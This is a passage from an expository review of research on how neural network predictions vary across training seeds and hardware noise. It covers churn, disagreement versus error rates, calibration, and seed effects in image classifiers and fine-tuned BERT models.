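The 100 linear models that differed by one bit made exactly the same predictions. Linear models still disagreed on 5.5% of photographs when every source of randomness varied, probably because the last batches leave each copy at a slightly different point near the same minimum. The convolutional network with one hidden layer and the MNIST network are partial exceptions to the saturation described above, since changing one bit produced only about half of the full disagreement. Summers and Dinneen suspect that the degree of instability depends on the model, the dataset and the amount of overfitting.

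Retraining a linear model with new seeds would turn up few of the conflicting predictions that Marx and colleagues found by searching, so the choice of method matters for linear models.

### Different weights or different functions

In the two-weight example, both copies end up making the same predictions, since (−1) × (−1) = 1. Large networks have many symmetries like this. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Different weights are therefore not enough to produce predictive multiplicity.

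Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to some point, copied it, slightly disturbed the copy's weights and trained both networks to the end on identical batches. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises along this line, forming a barrier, the networks lie in separate basins, or valleys, of the loss surface. Disturbing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. Reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible did not lower it. A better matching method might, but Kwok and colleagues think this unlikely because the same method does lower barriers between networks that start from different weights. The two networks' internal responses to the same images also differed, which again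 suggests that they compute different functions.

Sensitivity to small disturbances falls quickly during training. The same disturbance had much less effect when it came 0.5% of the way through, and after the halfway point only a disturbance about 10% as large as the starting weights produced a barrier. The gap between copies also did not grow exponentially, as it would if the factor 1 − ηλ stayed constant. The formula therefore explains why the gap can grow but not how fast.

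Summers and Dinneen appear to contradict this. When they trained 100 networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let a source of randomness vary, accuracy varied nearly as much as when that source varied from the start. However, Kwok and colleagues disturb the weights once, whereas a late change of data order disturbs them at every remaining step. A network that would recover from one disturbance can still drift away after thousands. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread of accuracy, not barriers, so their networks could have differed while staying in the same basin.

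Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches, a slower initial increase in the learning rate and a wider, shallower network all made training steadier, but even the last two together did not remove the instability at the start. Image networks that began from pretrained weights were generally much less sensitive than those that began from random ones.

### Hardware noise by itself

If changing one bit is enough to produce a different network, rounding noise should be too, and retraining with the same seed should give a network as different as a new seed would. The evidence is mixed. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, fixed the starting weights and batch order and found that accuracy still varied about three-quarters as much as with new seeds. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained an image generator 24 times with the same seed on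 several GPUs. The finished weights typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size, but the quality score (FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images) hardly changed.

| Study | Measure | Same seeds, hardware noise only | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morin and Willetts | Standard deviation of accuracy | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Churn | 3.7% | 8.0% (on CPU) |
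| Summers and Dinneen | Pairwise disagreement | 10.5% | 10.7% |
| Dufour and colleagues | Standard deviation of FID | 0.047 | 0.438 |

The last row is the outlier, and part of the reason may be that FID describes a whole set of images, so two generators could produce different individual pictures and still get the same score. But accuracy is an average too, and in the study by Summers and Dinneen it varied as much with hardware noise as with new weights. Dufour and colleagues, who used diffusion models, mention earlier work in which separately trained models of this type learned nearly the same mapping from noise to image. Diffusion models may be less prone to this divergence than classifiers.

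Accuracy on a single class can also change a lot even when overall accuracy changes little. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) recounts an earlier study by Pham and colleagues, in which variation that came only from software and hardware changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%.

According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful seeding and deterministic settings can make training exactly repeatable on one platform and software release, though generally not across GPU designs or software versions. *Hawkeye* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs, which add up products in ways specific to each design. *Verde* (2025) describes a library that performs the additions in the same order on any hardware, and *OPEN-1B* provides tools for auditing any step of its model's pretraining on GPUs or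 ordinary processors. These tools let an outsider confirm which network a training program produces, but they do not reduce predictive multiplicity, because another seed would still have produced a different network that was equally justifiable to use.

### Near-best models on tables and images

Most of these studies compare every finished run, and most use images. Apicella and colleagues compared only runs within a tolerance ε of the best one, and they used three tabular datasets (spoken letter names, handwritten digits reduced to 64 numbers each, and artificial waveforms) as well as two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). The tabular networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the image networks were ResNet-20s. They used dropout in every run.

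For each dataset and each of four batch sizes, they trained 100 networks varying only the starting weights, 100 varying only the batch order, 100 varying only the dropout masks and 100 varying all three, for a total of 8,000 networks. They then calculated ambiguity at ten values of ε between 0.1 and 3 percentage points.

On the tabular data, varying the starting weights had the largest effect. For the spoken letters with batches of 64, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.7 points when only the starting weights varied, 1.1 for batch order and 0.8 for dropout. Ambiguity was also highest when the starting weights varied, and varying all three sources together gave results close to those from varying the weights alone. The pattern was less clear for the waveforms.

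On images, the sources of randomness had much more similar effects. The standard deviation of accuracy stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points whichever source varied. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and mostly stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. These figures measure ambiguity across up to 100 networks, so they are not comparable with the 8–11% churn in the earlier experiments. On several datasets, conflicting predictions were concentrated in a small group of inputs, but on the two image datasets they were spread more widely.

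The number of near-best networks did not predict how much they disagreed. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights spread the accuracies widely, so fewer networks came within ε of the best, but those networks disagreed the most. Changing the batch order or the dropout masks gave larger sets of near-best networks with less disagreement. Set size cannot explain this result, because a larger set has more chances to contain networks that disagree.

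Apicella and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, using four methods that estimate which features of the input most influenced a prediction. These features were generally least similar when the networks' starting weights differed. The gap was again smaller for images.

The study's results cannot establish whether the contrast between tables and images comes from the data or from the networks, because no architecture was trained on both. The training settings also differed, with a learning rate of 0.001 for the tabular networks and 0.1 for the image networks. On the waveform data, with batches of 256, the tabular networks took only about 1,400 steps, compared with about 17,600 for CIFAR-10. A network that takes few, small steps probably stays closer to its starting point, so its predictions would depend more on the starting weights.

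### Does initialization matter most?

Other studies disagree about whether starting weights or data order matters more. Jordan (2023) lists several of them in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. Fort and colleagues found that starting weights mattered more when the learning rate was lower than ideal, while Bouthillier and colleagues found that data order mattered more. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) reports that churn between pairs of models ranged more widely when only the batch order varied than when only the starting weights did, which also suggests that data order matters more.

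Jordan's replication of Summers and Dinneen suggests that training length explains part of the conflict. It used CIFAR-10 with separate seeds for starting weights, data order and augmentation, and 4,000 runs per setting. After one pass through the training data, varying only one source gave 25–40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 points, against 0.160 for all three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Jordan also multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001. After 128 passes, the changed and unchanged runs disagreed on 5.14% of test photographs, compared with 5.19% for runs with entirely different seeds. In short training, the same change gave 7.0–7.5% disagreement, against about 8.5% for new seeds. A tiny initial difference evidently takes time to have its full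 effect, so its size still matters after a short run.

Training length does not fully explain why some sources of randomness affect scores more than others. Dufour and colleagues trained image generators for 400,000 steps and still found differences. Varying only the random noise added to each example during training produced 77% of the full spread in scores, compared with 67% for starting weights alone and 51% for data order alone.

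The learning rate has a less consistent effect. When Summers and Dinneen lowered it from 0.4 to 0.1, disagreement rose by about one point whether the starting weights (10.7% to 11.7%) or the data order (10.6% to 11.6%) varied. In contrast, Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*, found less variation in scores between seeds at low learning rates and large batch sizes. They stopped every run at the same accuracy, while Summers and Dinneen trained for a fixed number of passes, which may explain the opposite results. Raising the rate too far also increases variation. Jordan's runs varied least at 0.5, the rate with the best average accuracy, and doubling it raised the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

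Architecture affects the total amount of disagreement more than it affects the ranking of the sources. Disagreement rose to 40.8% when Summers and Dinneen made their ResNet-14 eight times narrower and fell to 3.8% when they made it eight times wider. The wider networks were also more accurate, which leaves less room for disagreement. At almost every width, a one-bit change produced nearly the full amount of disagreement.

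Among studies of image classifiers, the ablation by Bhojanapalli and colleagues is still the strongest evidence that initialization is the main source of churn. Changing only the starting weights gave 7.87% churn, almost as much as the 7.96% from varying all the sources together. Changing only the data order and augmentation gave 5.74%, which is still 72% of the full churn. Each setting had only five runs, but the gap between the two results is about ten times the reported error. Initialization therefore seems to lead in some settings, particularly with small networks and short or gentle training, but in long training of image classifiers the other sources usually produce most of the disagreement on their own.

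Language models show a similar pattern, though the evidence covers only overall loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. Each setting had only five models, so these differences are weak evidence that the settings differ.

A retraining study can most simply vary every source of randomness, which takes no more compute than varying one. A study that varied only dropout on tabular data like Apicella's would underestimate multiplicity. Varying only the data order would have missed about a quarter of the churn that Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured.

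## How many predictions change, and which ones

Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured churn on five image datasets, doing ten runs on each with different starting weights, batch order and augmentation. The datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), iNaturalist (photographs of several thousand species) and SVHN (house numbers in street photographs). They used ResNets with 50 or 56 layers on every dataset except SVHN, where they used LeNet5, a much smaller and older design.

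| Dataset | Accuracy | Error rate | Churn | Churn on inputs that one run gets right | Churn on inputs that it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.97% | 6.03% | 5.72% | 2.62% | 53.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.26% | 26.74% | 26.77% | 11.42% | 68.77% |
| ImageNet | 76.00% | 24.00% | 15.22% | 5.87% | 44.77% |
| iNaturalist | 60.97% | 39.03% | 26.99% | 9.45% | 54.28% |
| SVHN | 87.16% | 12.84% | 14.30% | 5.90% | 70.39% |

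The last two columns take one run of each pair as a reference and divide the inputs by whether that run classified them correctly.

Accuracy figures show almost none of this variation. On ImageNet, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.11 percentage points, or about 55 of the 50,000 photographs normally used for testing, but two runs gave different predictions for about 7,600 of the 50,000.

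Churn is far higher on the inputs that a run gets wrong, but on most datasets a run gets many more inputs right. Multiplying the columns out shows how often each combination of answers occurs when two runs classify the same photograph:

| Dataset | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong, different classes | Both wrong, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
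| CIFAR-100 | 64.9% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| ImageNet | 71.5% | 8.9% | 6.3% | 13.3% |
| iNaturalist | 55.2% | 11.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% |
| SVHN | 82.0% | 10.3% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

When two runs conflict on CIFAR-10, one of them is right about six times out of seven, so the seed usually determines whether the answer is right. On iNaturalist, both runs are wrong in more than half of the conflicts. The last column contains the errors that comparing two runs cannot reveal.

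These results date from 2021 and come from even older network designs. The medical-image study by Lockfisch and colleagues covers three newer designs (ConvNeXt, GC ViT and EfficientNet) as well as a ResNet. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% with ConvNeXt to 50% with an EfficientNet. Both are newer designs, which suggests that the task matters at least as much as the age of the architecture. These percentages count disagreement across 50 copies, so churn between two copies would be lower. The copies of each network also shared pretrained weights, which probably reduced their disagreement.

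### Why churn is often close to the error rate

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, churn almost equals the error rate, although it could be anything from zero to twice that rate.

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of models on separate datasets of the same size. When both models fitted their training data perfectly, they disagreed on new inputs about as often as each was wrong. This held for neural networks, decision trees and kernel methods, and Nakkiran and Bansal proved it for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, under certain assumptions about the data.

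Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the match nearly survives when both networks see the same data and only the seed differs. This was surprising, because networks trained on the same examples might be expected to make the same mistakes. They trained 100 copies of a ResNet-18 per setting on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs:

| What differed between the two runs | Error rate | Disagreement |
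|---|---|---|
| Training photographs and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training photographs only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the photographs only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

With separate data, disagreement is slightly above the error rate. With the same data and a new seed, it is about a tenth below.

Their explanation depends on calibration, a property of the whole collection of runs. Let $q_c(x)$ be the share of all possible runs that assign input x to class c. The collection is calibrated if these shares match the true frequencies. For example, among the photographs that 30% of runs call a cat, 30% really are cats.

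Disagreement follows from the shares alone. Two independent runs both choose class c with probability $q_c(x)^2$, so they choose the same class with probability $\sum_c q_c(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$\text{expected disagreement} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\sum_c q_c(x)^2.$$

The error rate also depends on the true class y. A run is right about x with probability $q_y(x)$, the share of runs that choose the true class, so

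$$\text{expected error} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[\,q_y(x)\,] = 1 - \mathbb{E}\sum_c \mathbf{1}[y=c]\;q_c(x).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=c]$ is 1 when the true class is c and 0 otherwise. Calibration means that, among inputs with the same value of $q_c$, the average of this indicator is $q_c$. Replacing the indicator with $q_c$ in the expected error gives $1 - \mathbb{E}\sum_c q_c(x)^2$, which is the expected disagreement.

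Suppose that for each of 100 photographs, 70% of runs predict cat, 20% dog and 10% fox. Two runs agree with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so on average they disagree on 46% of the photographs. If the collection of runs is calibrated, 70 of the photographs show cats, 20 dogs and 10 foxes. A run is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1, also 0.54, so the error rate is 46% too. If only 50 of the photographs show cats, 30 dogs and 20 foxes, the runs still disagree on 46%, but their error rate rises to 57%, so they agree with each other more often than they are right.

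With two classes, both formulas reduce to the average of 2q(1−q), where q is the share of runs that predict yes for a given input. The quantity 2q(1−q) is half the per-input disagreement μ(x).

Calibration is a condition on groups of inputs, so it does not make disagreement equal error on each input. According to Jiang and colleagues, earlier tests found that many inputs have more disagreement than error and many others have more error than disagreement, and these differences roughly cancel out. They report that this rules out a simpler explanation, in which every input is either easy enough for all runs to get right or so hard that runs guess at random, because error and disagreement would then match on each input.

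Jiang and colleagues do not prove that a collection of networks will be calibrated, but experiments in *Distributional Generalization* give some intuition for why it might be. Nakkiran and Bansal gave a share of the training photographs in one CIFAR-10 class the label of another class, then trained a wide ResNet until it fitted the labels. On new photographs, the network gave that wrong label to about the same share of the class. The most accurate possible classifier would never give the wrong label if fewer than half of the labels were wrong. They found a similar pattern in AlexNet, an early image network that classifies only 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. It called 20.9% of the dogs terriers, close to the true share of 22.4%, although it was often mistaken about which dogs were terriers.

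A network that fits its training labels closely behaves somewhat as if it picked its predictions at random, in proportion to each label's frequency among similar training examples. The true label is like another draw from the same distribution. If runs with different seeds draw independently, two runs will disagree with each other about as often as either disagrees with the true label.

### Where the match breaks down

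The results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues test the theory on data that was not used to build it. The ratio of churn to error is 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on CIFAR-100, but 1.11 on SVHN, 0.69 on iNaturalist and 0.63 on ImageNet. Training the CIFAR networks without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised error to 8.4% on CIFAR-10 and 31.4% on CIFAR-100. Churn rose to 8.4% and 32.2%, as the theory predicts. The ResNet-14s of Summers and Dinneen, with about 10% error and 10.7% disagreement, also fit the theory.

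The gap between error and disagreement equals the share of inputs on which both runs make the same mistake, minus the share on which the first run is wrong and the second is right. For CIFAR-100 both shares are 8.4%, so error equals disagreement. The shares are 13.3% and 4.5% for ImageNet, and 17.8% and 5.8% for iNaturalist. The networks for these two datasets share far more mistakes than a calibrated collection would.

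There are several possible reasons. Some test labels may be wrong or debatable, as when a photograph shows two objects, and every run may then give the same reasonable answer and be marked wrong. The networks may also not have fully fitted their training data. Nakkiran and Bansal state their conjecture for classifiers that fit the training labels perfectly, and report that networks do not copy label noise when training stops early. An ImageNet ResNet-50 trained for 90 passes over the training set usually misclassifies a sizeable share of its training photographs. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

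Small networks trained on tabular data also disagree with each other less often than they make errors. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained networks with two hidden layers on nine chemistry benchmarks, with tasks such as predicting whether a drug candidate is toxic. Each run used a new seed and its own random resample of the training set, and any two resamples had about 40% of the original examples in common. Two runs disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules, depending on the benchmark. These rates were 52% to 77% of the error rate, even though resampling should bring disagreement closer to error than a new seed alone.

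Jiang and colleagues proposed using disagreement to estimate the error rate on new, unlabelled data. They proved that the two differ by at most the calibration error, which measures how far the vote shares are from the true frequencies. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, criticize this theory because measuring the calibration error on new data requires labels, and with labels one can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues later added this caveat to their paper.

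Kirsch and Gal also argue that the theorem nearly restates its assumption. Expected disagreement is the error rate the collection would have if the true labels followed its vote shares, and calibration means that they do. Their proof takes a few lines and applies to any model that outputs probabilities, including a single network.

To test whether calibration can be assumed, they trained 25 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Three measures of calibration all got worse as the test included inputs with more disagreement, and they were worse still on CINIC-10. The same happened on ImageNet. The bound is therefore weakest for the inputs where disagreement matters most. It is also loose in ordinary cases. In the runs by Jiang and colleagues that differed only in starting weights, it allowed a gap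 of 9.8 points, while the actual gap was 3.0.

This criticism concerns the explanation more than the pattern. Kirsch and Gal found that error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and they concluded that the calibration measures do not explain this. The match between disagreement and error is a useful rule of thumb for image classifiers that fit their training data, but it does not replace measuring churn. On ImageNet, it would have given an estimate of 24% instead of the measured 15%.

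The link also suggests that more accurate networks should disagree less. Lockfisch and colleagues tested this by comparing two sizes of EfficientNet, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights, using 50 copies of each per dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in share of images on which all 50 copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points |
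| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points |
| Eye (OCT) scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points |

With the larger networks, agreement rose on the two datasets where accuracy also rose by several points and stayed about the same on the others. On the X-rays, the overall share of images with unanimous agreement hardly changed when the larger network replaced the smaller one, but 5.2% of the images either gained or lost unanimous agreement.

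### Why accuracy stays nearly constant

Two runs have similar accuracy even when they disagree on thousands of inputs. To investigate why, Jordan trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, 240,000 runs in all. The shortest setting had no training, so those networks were evaluated with their random starting weights.

| Passes through the training data | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
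|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

Average accuracy after 64 passes was 94.42%. Jordan found that whether a run of this length gets one photograph wrong has almost no bearing on whether it gets another wrong, beyond how difficult each photograph is.

In the CIFAR-10 test set, 36.2% of the runs classified one photograph correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 22.0% of runs (0.362 × 0.607) would have classified both correctly, and 21.8% did. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of photographs in the test set, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

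A run's accuracy is therefore like the total of 10,000 independent coin flips, each with its own bias. Simulating such flips gave a standard deviation of 0.145 points, against 0.149 in the real runs. The simulation underestimates the spread when training is short. After four passes over the training data, it gave 0.22 points, against 0.56 in the real runs, because some briefly trained networks are more likely than others to be right on any given example.

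Independence and calibration together give a formula for yes/no tasks. Suppose a share q of runs say yes to an input. Whether a run errs on it is then a coin flip with variance q(1−q), whichever answer is correct. For a calibrated collection, the expected error at that value of q is 2q(1−q), exactly twice as much. The average variance per input is therefore half the error rate, and averaging over n independent inputs divides it by n:

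$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}.$$

The exact formula adds a term for real differences in quality between runs, which is tiny after long training. Jordan tested the formula without this term on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. It explained 99.6% of the variation across tasks in the spread of accuracy. By the same reasoning, the right-hand side is an upper limit when there are more than two classes.

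For a yes/no classifier with a 10% error rate and 10,000 test inputs, the variance of test accuracy across runs is 0.10 / 20,000 = 0.000005, so the standard deviation is about 0.22 percentage points. Calibration also implies that two runs disagree on about 10% of the inputs, or about 1,000.

Two runs can conflict on 1,000 inputs and still have similar accuracy because the conflicts mostly cancel out. On each of these inputs, one run is right and the other is wrong, and each run is equally likely to be the right one. The difference in their scores is therefore like the difference between heads and tails in 1,000 fair flips, which is typically about 32. That is 0.32 points of accuracy, close to the 0.22 × √2 ≈ 0.31 points expected for the difference between two independent runs when the standard deviation across runs is 0.22 points.

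The number of conflicts grows in proportion to the size of the test set, while the accuracy gap shrinks as the test set grows. The ratio of churn to the accuracy gap is therefore a poor measure of how unstable a model is. Prastalo and Jablonka stress that predictions changed 3 to 14 times as much as accuracy did, but much of that ratio would be expected if each conflict were equally likely to favor either model. For seven of their yes/no benchmarks, the last column of this table gives the average gap expected under that assumption, given the churn and the number of test molecules.

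| Benchmark | Test molecules | Churn | Average accuracy gap between two runs (points) | Gap expected from chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | 76 | 16.8% | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| CYP2D6 | 106 | 13.3% | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Pgp | 194 | 10.3% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| BACE | 242 | 16.1% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| BBB-Martins | 324 | 8.0% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| BBBP | 326 | 8.5% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| AMES | 1,164 | 15.2% | 1.6 | 0.9 |

On five of the seven datasets, the observed gap is within half a point of the gap expected by chance. On CYP2D6 and AMES it is clearly larger, which suggests that some resamples of the training data produced better models than others.

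### Do some seeds give better models?

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, at about 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Training longer, with 500 seeds, gave a similar spread, from 90.14% to 91.41%. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each, and the best and worst seeds differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Computer-vision researchers often treat a half-point gain on ImageNet as a real advance, so Picard suspected that many published improvements are partly due to a lucky seed.

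Picard also concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread of accuracy did not narrow with further training. Jordan's results contradict this. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 photographs and compared each run's accuracy on both. A better seed should produce a network that does well on both halves. After 64 passes, the runs in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

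Picard's figures are consistent with this. With an error rate of about 10% on 10,000 photographs, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 0.22 points, almost exactly the spread that Picard saw. A lucky seed suits a particular set of test photographs, which strengthens the warning about published gains, since a gain that came from the seed would vanish on new photographs.

Jordan estimated how much accuracy varies between runs on the full population of photographs that the test set was drawn from. The standard deviation was only 0.033 percentage points for the long CIFAR-10 runs and 0.034 for 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. On the ImageNet test set, it was 0.118.

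After long training of an image classifier, nearly all runs from one procedure are about equally good, so almost every run belongs in the empirical Rashomon set. A cutoff on measured accuracy therefore mostly removes runs that were unlucky on the held-out data. Lockfisch and colleagues reached a similar view when validation scores failed to identify the best of their 50 copies.

Seeds do make a lasting difference in some other respects. Jordan tested the same 1,000 ImageNet networks on collections of unusual images:

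| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs collected in the same way) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual positions and settings) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 |

Accuracy on drawings has a standard deviation of 0.257 points across runs, so the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more than a point on average. Runs that did better on drawings also tended to do somewhat better on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like images, but not on ObjectNet. So a seed can produce a network that is slightly better at drawings without being better in general, and a test on ordinary photographs would not reveal it.

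Robustness can differ far more across seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often software can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's prediction. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8 points and a range of 83 points. On one dataset, a seed that did well on one set of test inputs nearly always did well on a second set, with a correlation of 96%, but on another dataset the correlation was 46%. Two runs with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how suitable they are for a system that has to withstand tampering.

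### Which inputs change

Bhojanapalli and colleagues connect churn to confidence, which they define as the gap between a network's highest and second-highest scores. They prove that two runs can predict different classes for an input only if the total distance between their scores exceeds the smaller of their two confidence gaps. Two confident runs therefore disagree only when their scores are far apart.

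Suppose run A gives a photograph 0.80 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", a gap of 0.60. Run B predicts "dog" with 0.51 against 0.49, a gap of 0.02. Each score has moved by 0.31, so the total distance is 0.62. Whenever two runs predict different classes, the total distance must be at least the sum of their gaps, which is a stricter requirement than the one in the published result. If run A had given 0.55 and 0.45, run B could have reached the same scores with a total distance of only 0.12.

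Low confidence makes a conflict between runs possible, but whether one occurs also depends on how much their scores differ, and the difference is often large. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured it with a score-based version of churn. They divided each network's scores by its highest score, then took half the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' scores. The result was 35% on ImageNet, compared with 15% for ordinary churn, and 71% on iNaturalist, compared with 27%.

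Two attempts to reduce churn suggest that the distance between networks' scores matters more than how confident the scores are. Adding a penalty that pushed every network towards more confident scores reduced churn only slightly, from 15.2% to 14.9% on ImageNet and from 5.7% to 5.6% on CIFAR-10. Training two networks side by side, with a penalty for differences between their scores, reduced it to 11.5% on ImageNet and 4.3% on CIFAR-10. The second method also made the networks slightly more accurate, which accounts for a small part of the reduction in churn.

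One network's confidence is also an imperfect guide to which inputs are unstable. Prastalo and Jablonka selected the 30% of test molecules most in need of human review in two ways, first by how uncertain a single model's scores were and then by how much the prediction changed in one extra retraining. The second method was better on every dataset, and the molecules it selected accounted for 58% to 100% of the changed predictions. Their runs also differed in training data, so this is only indirect evidence about seeds. It does suggest that the same inputs tend to be unstable from one retraining to the next, since a single comparison would otherwise do little to identify them.

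Unstable inputs are often ones that a network gets wrong. On ImageNet, the second run disagrees with 45% of the first run's wrong answers but only 6% of its right ones. This is partly because two runs that are both right must agree, while two that are both wrong can differ. Lockfisch and colleagues found the same pattern in medical images. Disagreement was concentrated on particular images, and the copies rarely disagreed on images that most of them diagnosed correctly. However, all 50 copies gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images, so agreement is evidence of stability and only indirectly evidence that a diagnosis is right.

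Disagreement between very different models also seems to depend on features of the input. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from an image, how much several large image models will disagree about it. Its predictions correlated with the measured disagreement at about 0.7 on ImageNet-V2 and between 0.41 and 0.66 on nine other datasets. The large models differ in architecture and training data as well as seed, so part of what the small network learned may not apply to retraining with only a different seed.

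When the inputs describe people, predictions can be less stable for some groups than for others. Kulynych and colleagues found that instability differed across demographic groups in classifiers trained with privacy noise. Ordinary retraining could have a similar effect wherever error rates differ. If a classifier errs on 5% of the cases in one group and 15% in another, and churn matches error within each group, a new seed changes decisions three times as often in the second group. Churn can also differ from error here, as it does on ImageNet. If every run makes the same mistakes about a group, that group will have a high error rate and low churn, and a study that measures only disagreement will count its members as stable.

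## Seed variation in language models

Developers usually build a language model in stages, each with its own random seed. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the network to predict words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights with a much smaller set of examples, such as posts that people have labelled toxic or harmless. A researcher can repeat the whole process with new seeds, or keep one pretrained network and repeat only the fine-tuning, which takes far less computation. Both methods count as retraining because they change the weights.

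A single trained model can give different answers to the same question because of random sampling, without any retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured this sampling noise by running nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Two of the tests had only 30 and 40 questions. If a model answers each question independently, the standard deviation on 30 questions cannot exceed about 9 points, the value for 30 coin flips, so the highest figures are probably gaps between the best and worst seeds. A study of training seeds has to keep this noise out, either by always taking the top-scoring word (greedy decoding) or by averaging over many answers.

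### Fine-tuning BERT many times

Much of the early work used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 in base and large versions. Jordan reports that Dodge and colleagues (2020) substantially raised BERT-large's validation score by fine-tuning it many times and keeping the best run. To test whether such a gain carries over to new data, Jordan fine-tuned each version 1,000 times on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

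| | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (points) | 0.21 | 2.08 |

The BERT-base runs differed little in true quality. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set, so choosing the best run mostly selects for luck. The BERT-large runs differed much more in quality, with test accuracy varying by more than 15 points, so choosing the best one helps. A tolerance ε therefore matters more for BERT-large, because some of its runs are too poor to belong in the empirical Rashomon set. Part of the instability comes from the training recipe. Jordan cites Mosbach and colleagues (2020), who suggest raising the learning rate gradually at the start, training longer at a lower rate and correcting a bias in the optimizer.

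Jordan's figures are average scores and do not show which sentence pairs changed. An accuracy gap between two runs does set a lower limit on their churn, because the runs can score differently only where they answer differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the runs on HANS, a harder test designed to expose models that rely on shallow cues. One simple case asks whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on such cases ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, so the best and worst runs must have disagreed on about two-thirds of them.

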